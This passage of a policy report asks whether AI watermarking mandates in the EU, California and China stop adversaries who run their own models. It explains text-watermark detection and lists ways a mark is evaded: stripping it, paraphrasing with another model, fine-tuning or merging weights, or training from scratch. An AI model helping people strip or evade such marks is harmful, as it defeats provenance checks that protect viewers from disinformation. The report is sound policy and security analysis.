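# Do AI watermarking mandates fail against adversaries who run or train their own models?

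## How AI output is marked, and the ways an adversary can avoid the mark

AI watermarking hides a machine-readable signal in text, images, audio or video that an AI system produces, so that software can later recognise the material as synthetic. The European Union, China, California and other jurisdictions now require AI providers to watermark their output or attach an equivalent record to the files. This report calls such a law a marking mandate, and uses "mark" for any machine-readable sign, in the content or attached to it, that AI made or altered it. Providers can mark only what passes through their own systems, but a hostile state or a capable group can download or train a model and run it without a provider to add a mark. Experts disagree about how much a mandate is worth in such cases.

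A fake video from the first days of the 2026 war with Iran illustrates the difficulty of identifying AI output by its watermark. On March 2, two days after the United States and Israel began their military operation, a YouTube account posted footage of a burning warship under the description "Massive Fire Erupts Aboard U.S. Aircraft Carrier". Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, checked the clip with Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Gemini found no trace of SynthID, the watermark that Google hides in the output of its own models, but its reply noted that another tool might still have made the video. Other evidence indicated that the clip was fake. The jets melted into the flight deck, and Hive Moderation, a forensic detector (software that uses statistical traces to judge whether unmarked content is synthetic), rated it 100% likely to be AI-generated.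 According to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*, the BBC's verification team found that AI-generated footage and fabricated satellite images of the war drew hundreds of millions of views.

Eight months later, the same site found SynthID in a similar fake. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) concerns an Instagram clip that purported to show drone damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. The maker of the bridge video had used Google's AI, while the maker of the warship video had either used something else or removed the mark.

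### Watermarks, signed metadata and logs

A watermark is a signal in the content's word choices, pixel values or sound that people do not notice but a detector can read. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* states that SynthID usually survives rescaling, recolouring and compression, though enough alterations in a row can make it undetectable. This robustness limits how much information a watermark can hold. It typically establishes only that a particular company's system made or edited the content.

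Signed metadata is a record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and what happened to it. The most widely used format is Content Credentials, from an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The program that creates the file writes the record and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody alters the file without properly updating the record. The record can name the software, list the edits and state whether AI was used, and a camera can attach one to an ordinary photograph. But a screenshot removes the record, and an upload or a change of file format may do so too. OpenAI had attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that it added SynthID to them in May 2026, in partnership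 with Google, because metadata can be lost in these ways. It added SynthID to audio in July.

With logging, the provider keeps a copy of each output, or a fingerprint of it (a short code, computed from the content, that changes little when someone crops or compresses the file), and compares suspect files with these records. Logging adds nothing to the content, so an adversary has no mark to remove. But only the provider can run the search, and it must keep a record of everything its users generate. Heavily rewording a text defeats the match much as it defeats a watermark.

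These methods are applied at different stages, which determines who can leave them out. Metadata and logs are created after generation. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) classifies watermarks by the stage at which they are added. A provider can mark a finished picture by using a small neural network to add a faint pattern that encodes a message, 64 bits long in the paper's experiments, which a second network can read. It can also mark content during generation by altering the sampling, for instance the random noise an image generator starts from or the draw that picks the next word of a text. Or the developer can put the mark into the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, by training the model on marked material until it produces marked content on its own. Rebuffi and colleagues did this to image generators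 with 10,000 to 100,000 further training steps.

Gesny and Giboulot (2026) observe in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* that companies mostly mark images after generation, because the alternatives are hard to fit into existing infrastructure. This is not a problem for a company that keeps its model behind a service. It offers almost no protection when anyone can download the model, because the marking step is a line in the accompanying code that, as Rebuffi and colleagues point out, a user can delete. Marking during sampling fails in the same way, since whoever runs the model also runs the sampling. Only a mark in the weights stays with a downloaded copy, and how long it lasts depends on what the new holder does to those weights.

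### A text watermark worked through

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a text watermark simple enough to work through by hand. A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, but the arithmetic below treats every token as a word. At each step, the model scores every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 or more, turns the scores into probabilities and randomly draws one token according to those probabilities.

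Software applies the watermark just before the model draws each word. It combines a secret key with the preceding word and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a favoured group, a fraction g of the whole, and the rest. It then adds a small constant to the scores of the favoured words. The split changes with the preceding word, so readers don't see any word turn up suspiciously often.

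The constant has a large effect only when more than one next word is likely. A constant of 2 multiplies a word's odds by about 7.4. If "big" and "large" are equally likely and only "large" is in the favoured group, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the model has written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, "Obama" stays above 99% even when it falls outside the favoured group.

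To test a text, the detector needs the key but not the model. It repeats the sorting at every position and counts the favoured words. A writer who knows nothing of the key lands in the favoured group with probability g each time, so a text of T words should contain about gT favoured ones. If G is the number actually found, the detector computes

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)),

which is the surplus of favoured words measured in standard deviations. Suppose T = 200, g = 0.5 and G = 140. Chance alone would give 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √50, about 7.1. The surplus is 40, so z is about 5.7, and unmarked text reaches that by luck only about once in 130 million times. Length does much of the work here. The same 70% share in a 20-word post means 14 favoured words and a z of 1.8, which one unmarked post in 17 would match.

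A provider has to choose the z at which it declares a text marked. At a threshold of 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the false positive rate, the share of unmarked content wrongly reported as marked, at 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a platform that screened a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 30. In their test on 200-token passages from a small open model, the average passage contained about 160 favoured tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the passages it missed were predictable text, typically something the model had memorised.

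The formula also assumes that each word is an independent coin toss, but words in real prose aren't independent. When a writer repeats a phrase, any favoured word in it is counted again, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score produces more false positives in practice than theory predicts, and describes an exact binomial test as an alternative.

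Deployed systems use variations of this idea. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the mark that the company puts into text from its Claude models, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. This design changes only the source of the randomness in word choice, using the key and the few preceding words instead of an ordinary random number. To detect the mark, Anthropic compares the words with the choices that the key would have produced. This method also needs enough words that the model was free to choose. A sentence that introduces Newton's *Principia* has one correct next word, "Mathematica", and a model that only corrects somebody's punctuation chooses too few words to leave a detectable mark.

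### What a detector can and cannot establish

The calculation depends on the key. With the wrong key, a detector can't distinguish text from another company's marked model from human prose. In both cases, about half the words are favoured and z is near zero, as they are for text from a model with no mark. Anthropic acknowledges that its key can show how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text, but cannot show that a human or another AI wrote it. Detection can be limited to one company's content even where companies share a technique. OpenAI's images carry SynthID, yet Google says that Gemini currently recognises only content from Google's own tools, and OpenAI's checker was limited to OpenAI's content at launch. Somebody who wants to know whether any AI made a picture would have to consult every provider's detector, and those detectors would still miss pictures from models whose operators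 add no mark.

A negative result from a provider's own detector also doesn't reliably rule out that provider's AI. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude's output may test negative because it came from a model that predates marking, was heavily edited or paraphrased, is a very short passage, or lost its metadata when someone re-saved the file. OpenAI accordingly designed its checker to report no conclusion when it finds nothing. Google's help page says that a missing SynthID mark means Google's AI did not create or edit the image, but contradicts this further down, where it says that repeated alteration can make the mark undetectable. The check did not justify Gemini's conclusion that Google's AI had not made the warship video.

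Outsiders without the key are in an even worse position. For Claude's text that means most people, since Anthropic offers detection only in private preview to regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and certain other organisations. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested from responses alone whether Claude Fable 5.1 carries the watermark Anthropic says it does. Using a method other researchers had published, Desyatirikov had the model copy a string of digits and then pick one of four words, many times over. If a watermark depends on the preceding text, the picks should shift with the digits. None of the first ten configurations revealed a mark, although the same test found one in a small open model that Desyatirikov had marked for comparison.

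Experiments on the open model suggested a possible reason. Some watermarks skip any context that has already occurred, and if the prompt counts as an occurrence, copying digits from it switches off the mark where the test looks for it. Whether Claude works this way is unknown. A redesigned probe found a shift, but the model refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the digit strings, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed beforehand.

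A positive result is stronger evidence, but only about origin. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector reported five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who had posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector. "Made or edited" is also a broad category that could include a real photograph somebody had retouched, and a Claude mark can appear on a human essay that Claude only translated. Nor does a mark show whether the events depicted are real. SynthID established that Google's AI was used to make or edit the Kerch video, but a second wave of attacks hit the bridge that same night, and by the next day press reports appeared to show that the arches and road deck really had collapsed.

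If a detector finds no watermark in a war video, the viewer knows little more about whether the video is authentic than before the check. How likely it is to be synthetic depends on how much unmarked synthetic material is in circulation, which no detector measures.

### Five routes for an adversary

An adversary who wants to pass off synthetic content as genuine has five routes, in rising order of effort:

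1. Use a hosted model as it is. A hosted model is one that users reach through its provider's service, so the provider controls the output and can mark it.
2. Strip the mark from a hosted model's output before publishing it.
3. Run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on machines of the adversary's own.
4. Fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on new data.
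5. Train a model from scratch.

The warship video could have come by any of them. Google's check excludes, at most, unaltered output from Google's own models.

An adversary can deceive people with a hosted model's marked output because most viewers never run a detector. The Kerch clip, for example, reached Instagram with its mark intact. Sometimes the adversary does not need to generate anything. Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, traced a viral video of missiles striking Tel Aviv to two linked accounts on Facebook and Instagram, whose captions disclosed that AI had made it. An account on X then posted the clip without the disclosure, under the Arabic words for "Israel is burning now". The four forensic detectors Malashenko tried rated it between 79% and 98.3% likely to be synthetic, and two identified Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as the possible source. Hosted output can also lack a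 mark without any tampering. For example, text from six of Anthropic's older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a user changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the word choices are.

Adversaries can use crude methods to hide or remove a mark. Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes*, drawing on an NBC News investigation, describes fake videos about the war in Ukraine, at least half of which displayed Sora's small logo. In some the logo was partly hidden, and in others overlaid text covered it. Covering the logo does not affect a hidden watermark or metadata. A screen recording removes the metadata, but removing the watermark takes more work, and how much depends on the scheme and the attacker's tools. For text, Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its mark, while light editing probably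 does not.

When an adversary runs an open-weight model, the provider does not handle the output before the adversary publishes it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, note that watermarks developed for hosted language models do not carry over to open-weight models, because the user controls decoding, the step that turns the model's scores into words. Unless the developer trained a mark into the weights, the output has no mark to remove. An own-model adversary is anyone who generates content with a model they have downloaded, adapted or trained themselves.

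Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and an adversary may do it for reasons unrelated to watermarking, such as teaching a model a regional dialect or a newspaper's house style. It can also remove a mark embedded in the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues evaluated the existing methods for watermarking open language models and found that the marks did not survive common modifications. Besides fine-tuning, these include merging, which combines the weights of several models, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. An adversary could therefore erase a mark without knowing it was there.

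Training a model from scratch requires data, specialists and computing power, in amounts that depend on what the model has to produce. An adversary who does this does not use anyone else's weights, so there is no inherited mark to find and no download for a developer to withdraw.

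## What marking laws require and whom they bind

The European Union, California and China all require companies that offer AI services to mark AI output. They differ in what they require of people who publish synthetic content, and of people who share, run or modify model weights. Those differences determine which of an adversary's five routes each law formally covers.

### The EU's duties on providers and publishers

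Two paragraphs of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act concern the marking of content. Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. A provider must ensure that the system's images, audio, video and text carry a machine-readable mark that other people can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, with some allowance for cost.

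Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. They must disclose that a deep fake is artificial. They must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. If a company uses a hosted video generator to fake a politician's speech, the generator's provider must put a mark in the file that software can detect, and the company must tell viewers that the speech is fake.

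Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July gave providers of systems already on the market by 2 August until 2 December to add marks. A provider or deployer that breaks either duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, and anyone may file a complaint with them. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules instead when one company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

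The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They do not bind courts, but regulators will use them. The Commission excludes source code, very short outputs such as captions and single words, and material that stays inside a closed industrial workflow from the marking duty. Images, audio and video generated before 2 August need no mark or label.

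Another exclusion, for translation, matters more for propaganda. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), the Commission treats AI translation as standard editing, so a provider need not mark a translated article, though it must mark a summary or a substantive rewrite. An outlet that writes propaganda in Russian and uses a hosted model only to translate it into German could therefore receive unmarked text from a provider that complies with the law. Some providers mark more than the law requires. For example, Claude's watermark can appear on translations.

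### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 does not name a marking technique. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and other independent experts drafted for the Commission and published on 10 June 2026. The code starts from the premise that no single technique now meets all four of the Act's requirements for content that circulates online. Signatories therefore mark images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs with both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed metadata recording whether AI made or altered the content. They may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, but these are not enough on their own.

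Plain text that users can copy and paste cannot hold metadata, so a watermark alone satisfies the Code, which calls for one only in text longer than 200 tokens. Most social media comments are far shorter than that, so a signatory can supply an operator with thousands of unmarked comments without breaking the Code. A stricter rule would achieve little for text that short.

Signatories must also give the public a free way to detect their marks. They may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because text watermarks are less reliable and a lay user could misread the result. Each company's detector recognises only that company's content, and signatories must address this by 2 February 2027. They can route queries to one another's detectors, add a publicly readable signpost that indicates which detector to use,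 build a shared detector, or use a comparable method.

The Code's testing rules come closest to dealing with adversaries. Signatories test whether their marks survive ordinary handling, including screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, round-trip translation and filming a screen with a camera. They also assess deliberate attacks, which the Code lists as copying, removal, regeneration and modification of the mark. But signatories decide which attacks are plausible for their product, and they use their own benchmarks until regulators recognise common ones. Inviting independent experts to attack the marks is optional. The Code sets no minimum share of marks that must survive, and its list covers only attacks on content that already carries a mark.

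Signing the Code is optional. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 50 and justify its own methods to regulators. The Commission suggests that the company compare those methods with the Code's measures, and warns that it can expect more requests for information. Regulators can also check whether signatories do what they promised.

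### Open weights under the EU rules

The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, proposed that developers of open-weight models build a mark into the weights so that it would stay with downloaded copies. In the final version, Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage model developers to watermark at the model level, and they define "encouraged" as purely voluntary. That version normally requires signatories' terms of use to ban deliberately removing or tampering with metadata marks, but for open-source systems and models it is enough to mention the practice in the documentation.

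As amended, Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from most of the Act but not from Article 50, which contains the marking requirement (text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer that gives away a working image generator must therefore make it mark its output, just as a company selling one must.

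Article 50 leaves a gap because its marking duty covers AI systems and does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission distinguishes a system, which people can use to generate content, from a component such as a model. Its guidelines exclude open-source components that do not amount to a system, so a developer that publishes weights without an application has no duty under Article 50 to mark anything. The Commission still encourages such developers to build in marking. It adds that marking may be one of the safety measures that another article requires for models posing "systemic risk", a class that the Act defines partly by a threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

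The duty passes instead to whoever turns the weights into a system. The Commission regards a company as the provider of a new system if it takes a generator already on the market, trains it on new data and puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a system only for its own use in the EU also counts as a provider. An adversary in Berlin with its own model would thus be both provider and deployer, and would have to watermark its fakes and label them. These duties give prosecutors and regulators grounds for charges if they find the group, but they do not make an unmarked file detectable in the meantime.

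The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues also excuses signatories from keeping the private signing key confidential where the deployment makes that impossible. A generator that runs on the user's own machine has to sign its metadata there, so the key must be on that machine, where the user may be able to copy it. A signature from such a program is therefore weaker evidence than one made on a company's server.

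### Foreign operators, soldiers and private individuals

The EU AI Act covers foreign providers and deployers if people use their system's output in the Union. The Commission limits this where the use in the EU is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. A foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that its content will reach the EU, and the Commission considers posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet enough to meet this test. A troll farm outside the EU that posts a deep fake video for German voters therefore has a duty to label it.

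If the troll farm belongs to an intelligence service, it may be exempt. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act when their operators use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity, so it covers contractors as well as ministries. It also covers foreign systems that are not on the EU market, provided their output is used in the Union exclusively for such purposes. Because the use must be exclusive, a contractor that also rented the same generator to advertisers would lose the exemption. But the text does not specify whose national security counts, and it is debatable whether propaganda aimed at European voters serves a national security purpose of the state that spreads it. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, criticises the exception more generally for adding legal uncertainty to an already complex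 area of security law.

Private individuals have a clearer exemption. The labelling duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the Commission's examples include individuals who spread deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity. An unpaid sympathiser who makes and posts a fake battle video therefore has no duty to label it. The exemption ends if the person regularly earns money from the activity or acts for an organisation. If somebody posted the warship video from the Iran war today, their duty under Article 50(4) would depend on facts about the account's owner that viewers cannot see. The tool's provider would still have to mark the video, because the personal exemption covers only deployers.

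Those who pass the content on have no duties under Article 50. Social networks and broadcasters that only transmit other people's material are not deployers, and the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and help users find those marks. Other EU laws may require more.

### California's rules for licensees and download sites

California's law covers fewer companies and fewer kinds of content than the EU's, but unlike the EU's it places duties on sites that distribute model weights. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, was enacted as SB 942 and amended in 2025 by AB 853. It took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video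 and audio. As far as feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, directly or through a link, and must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Providers must also publish a free detector and let users add a visible label. The law does not require marks on text, so it does not cover an operation that produces only articles and comments, whichever model the operation uses.

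According to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, the chairs of the EU working group on marking regard the European rules as aligned with California's. The two are broadly aligned on hosted image and video generators. But the EU also requires deployers acting professionally to tell viewers about deep fakes they make with these tools, a duty that California's act does not place on users.

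California also requires a provider that licenses its system to another company to make the licensee agree, by contract, to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This can work for an identifiable business customer. It is hard to apply to users of an open-weight model, because the developer usually doesn't know who they are, and revoking a licence does not delete their copies of the weights. Open-weight developers also may not meet the law's user threshold, since they cannot easily count people who run their models offline.

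The rule for download sites starts on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it applies to any website or application from which Californians can download the source code or weights of a generative AI system, including for free. These sites may not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the disclosures the act requires. Hugging Face, the best-known library of open models, fits the definition.

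The effect of the ban depends on some unresolved points of wording. It refers to disclosures "pursuant to" the section that binds providers with over a million users, so a site could argue that smaller developers' models are unaffected. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill described the ban without any such limit. It is also unclear how the ban applies to a bare set of weights. On one reading, a site could host weights bundled with code that adds a robust watermark, because the system as offered places a disclosure. Any competent user could still delete that code after the download and run the model unmarked. On a stricter reading, in which the model itself must produce marked content, many of the open-weight image, video and audio models now available would have to be removed or changed. Because the ban applies only to sites that act "knowingly", a site is protected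 until somebody alerts it to a particular model.

California's penalties are small compared with the EU's. Violators owe $5,000 per violation. For providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, each day counts as a separate violation, so one uninterrupted breach would cost about $1.8 million over a year. The daily rule in the California Business and Professions Code does not cover download sites. Only the attorney general and local government lawyers can sue, so a person injured by a deep fake cannot sue under this act.

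Some of these rules may already have changed. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the legislature was considering SB 1000, which would remove the million-user threshold and cut the deadline for revoking a licence to 72 hours. Without the threshold, the act would cover any publicly accessible generator, but it would still not cover a model that an adversary keeps private.

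### China's labelling measures

China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025, longer than either of the others. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies. The rules require providers to add visible or audible labels to synthetic content that could mislead the public, and to record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic and which service made it. They encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them. The compulsory machine-readable mark is weaker than the EU's two layers because a screenshot removes metadata.

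The measures partly make up for this by regulating the people and platforms that spread the content. Users who publish synthetic material must declare it, whichever tool they used, and platforms must look for metadata and other signs of AI generation. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply others with tools for doing so. Article 50 of the AI Act has no equivalent ban on removing labels. A provider may give a user content without a visible label on request, but it must first explain the user's duty to label the content and must keep records for at least six months, so investigators can ask the provider who received unlabelled output.

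These rules build on earlier Chinese regulations for services offered to the public in mainland China. An organisation that runs a generator only internally is not a provider under them. The measures set no special terms for open weights. A person in China who runs a downloaded model and posts the result on a Chinese platform must declare it. The measures have little practical effect on a Chinese group that posts to Facebook in English, because the platform checks that support them exist only on services operating in China.

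### How many providers mark their output

The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and recent companies. The Commission's updated list has 95 signatories for the provider section and 192 for the deployer section, and some signed both. The provider list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models, has also signed.

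The signatory totals are a poor guide to how much synthetic content carries a mark, because the provider section is also open to companies that sell marking or detection tools, and its signatories include Lufthansa and the Barcelona provincial council. The omissions are more informative. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, are not on the list, and neither are Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI, which all make image generators. These companies can comply with Article 50 without signing, but regulators have less advance information about how they do so.

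A count of the generators that mark their output would be better evidence. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU duty applied and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. The largest providers have since done more. OpenAI now marks its images in two ways, and Anthropic began marking Claude's output in August 2026. No comparable count yet covers the period since 2 December, when the transition for older systems ended. Outsiders would struggle to make one without access to each provider's watermark detector.

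The table shows who has a duty to mark, label or disclose under each of the three laws, for each of the five routes. It lists these duties whether or not any authority could enforce them.

| Route | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a hosted model as it is | The provider must mark. A professional publisher must label deep fakes and certain text. | A provider with over a million monthly users must mark images, video and audio. The publisher has no duty. | The provider must label. The publisher must declare the content. |
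| Strip the mark | The provider must make the mark robust as far as feasible. The publisher must still label. Article 50 does not ban stripping. | The provider must make the mark hard to remove. The person who strips it has no duty. | Nobody may maliciously strip a label or supply tools for it. |
| Run an open-weight model | A developer of bare weights has no duty. Whoever builds a system from them must mark, and a professional publisher must label. | From January 2027, download sites may not knowingly offer systems that do not mark. The user has no duty. | Only services open to the public must label. Anyone who posts the output must declare it. |
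| Fine-tune an open-weight model | Whoever puts the modified system into service under their own name becomes its provider and must mark. | A licensee must keep the marking function. Download sites have the same duty as for the original model. | As for an unmodified open-weight model. |
| Train a model from scratch | The adversary is the provider and must mark, unless the use is exclusively military or for national security. | Nobody has a duty unless the system is public and passes a million users. | Nobody must label until the model serves the public. Anyone who posts the output must declare it. |

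## The case that mandates mark only the honest

The EU's AI Act usually requires even an adversary who trains a model from scratch to watermark its output. Sceptics of marking mandates argue that this changes nothing, because the people the rule is meant to catch will ignore it. Companies and users who never planned to deceive anyone will mark their output, they say, and hostile content will circulate unmarked as before.

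The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, doubts that a government spreading disinformation would be "so polite as to watermark its output". It argued that states can develop their own generators and expected them to do so soon. The argument is stronger now that states can download a generator. Gleichauf and Geer (2024) are senior fellows at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, they reach the same conclusion on computer-security grounds, writing that entities that do not want to watermark "cannot be magically made part of any watermarking regime against their will".

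### Why the marks miss hostile operators

The argument starts from the fact that whoever operates the generator has to add the mark. Supporters of mandates also accept this. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, which urged the US government to order watermarking, acknowledges that watermarking "requires the cooperation of the companies to work". In *AI Watermarking*, a study of US and EU policy documents, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) add that a provider can decide for each output whether to mark it. A government with influence over a domestic AI company could therefore obtain unmarked output without downloading a model.

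Hostile operators have no reason to cooperate, and forcing them is hard. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, imagines a broad international agreement under which OpenAI, Hugging Face and every other major provider host only watermarked models. Even then, individuals and organisations could run unmarked models themselves, and small countries could attract AI companies with looser rules, as the Bahamas did with cryptocurrency firms. California's coming rule for download sites is a small step towards that scenario, but it will not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Gillmor and Stanley (2024), in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, doubt that anyone could force even all the large corporate image generators to join such a scheme.

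Developers of open-source models are based in particular countries, and at least one has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so Gleichauf and Geer go too far when they describe these models as existing "in no jurisdiction". But the description fits downloaded copies well enough. According to guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which Fábrega and colleagues quote, malicious actors who generate harmful content often use freely available models, or build small ones from open-source code, and can easily remove the safeguards.

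The last step in the argument is that these operators matter most for security. Gleichauf and Geer consider an imperfect test more tolerable in schools, where less is at stake, than in national security. The content a mandate misses is also not a random sample. Suppose that providers mark 95 of every 100 synthetic videos, and that three of the five unmarked ones come from a state operation that runs its own model. That coverage would satisfy a researcher counting synthetic videos, but a security service looking for the state operation would find none of its videos marked.

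This step is also the easiest to dispute, because it is a judgement about which deceptions matter. Ordinary people also make sexual deepfakes and run scams, often without the skill or patience to set up their own model. The sceptics' argument has less force against a mandate aimed mainly at these people.

### A small model of deterrence

An actor who wants to publish a deception can either use a hosted model or generate the content without a mark. Each route carries a burden that includes money, effort and the risk of exposure (the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if it happens). The actor takes the route with the smallest burden, and goes ahead only if the deception is worth more than that burden.

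The numbers in this example are invented. Using a hosted model to deceive costs an actor 1, and running their own model costs 4. The mandate then requires a mark in the hosted model's output. If exposure would cost the actor 18 and the mark exposes half of all deceptions, the mark adds an expected cost of 9, which raises the cost of the hosted model to 10. The actor would switch to their own model, so the mandate raises the cost of deception by 3, from 1 to 4, rather than by 9.

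| What the deception is worth to the actor | Before the mandate | After the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Does not bother | Does not bother |
| 3 | Uses a hosted model, at a cost of 1 | Gives up |
| 8 | Uses a hosted model, at a cost of 1 | Runs its own model, at a cost of 4 |
| 50 | Uses a hosted model, at a cost of 1 | Runs its own model, at a cost of 4 |

The mandate deters only actors who value the deception at between 1 and 4. The actor in the third row would give up if the hosted route were the only one.

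In general, let h be the cost of the hosted route before the mandate, m the cost that the mandate adds to it, and u the cost of the cheapest unmarked route. If u is greater than h, then

added cost = the smaller of m and (u − h).

If u is no greater than h, the actor already had no reason to use a hosted model, so the mandate has no effect. The cost of the cheapest unmarked route therefore caps the mandate's effect. A more robust watermark or a better detector raises m, but once the hosted route costs more than u, further improvement deters nobody else. In the example, raising the cost of the hosted route from 10 to 100 would not change any row of the table.

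Adversaries may have an easier way to get unmarked text than running their own model. EFF points out that they can have a second, weaker AI reword a marked text. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested rewording with Google's SynthID-Text on a small open model. The detector found the mark in four of five original texts and in none after GPT-4o paraphrased or summarised them. The evidence is weak, because even the originals scored close to the detection threshold. But if rewording cost 2 in the example, the mandate would raise an adversary's cost by only 1 for text.

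Weak detection can keep the effect below the cap. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, was "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public. If the mark exposes one deception in ten instead of one in two, the risk adds 1.8 and the hosted route costs 2.8. That is still cheaper than running a model, so the actor stays on the hosted route despite the risk. The mandate then deters only actors who value the deception at between 1 and 2.8.

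The mandate also adds less cost per campaign for groups that run more campaigns. Suppose that 3 of the 4 units are for setting up the model once and 1 is for each campaign. A group that runs ten campaigns pays 13 in total, against 10 on the hosted route before the mandate, so the mandate adds 0.3 per campaign. Organised groups that deceive people regularly are therefore the least affected, even before counting any advantage in money or skill. How much deterrence the cap leaves depends on what real operators would have to pay, which is an empirical question.

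Airport security offers a case of this kind of switching. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article on Enders's work, describes the substitution as one for one. The parallel is loose, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such research, cautions that studies of that period may not apply even to today's airports. But switching should, if anything, be easier for propagandists, because a video from an unmarked generator can do the same job as one from a marked generator, while a kidnapping is a poor replacement for a hijacking.

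### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of mandates often run together three claims: that mandates do not deter capable states, that they deter nobody, and that they do harm.

The calculation supports the claim about capable states, provided that an unmarked generator costs a state little compared with what it hopes to gain. Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024), call watermarking "only a minimal deterrent for sophisticated adversaries". But a mark can still expose an operator it failed to deter, because staff at a state-backed operation may use a hosted model out of habit or haste. How often they do so is an empirical question.

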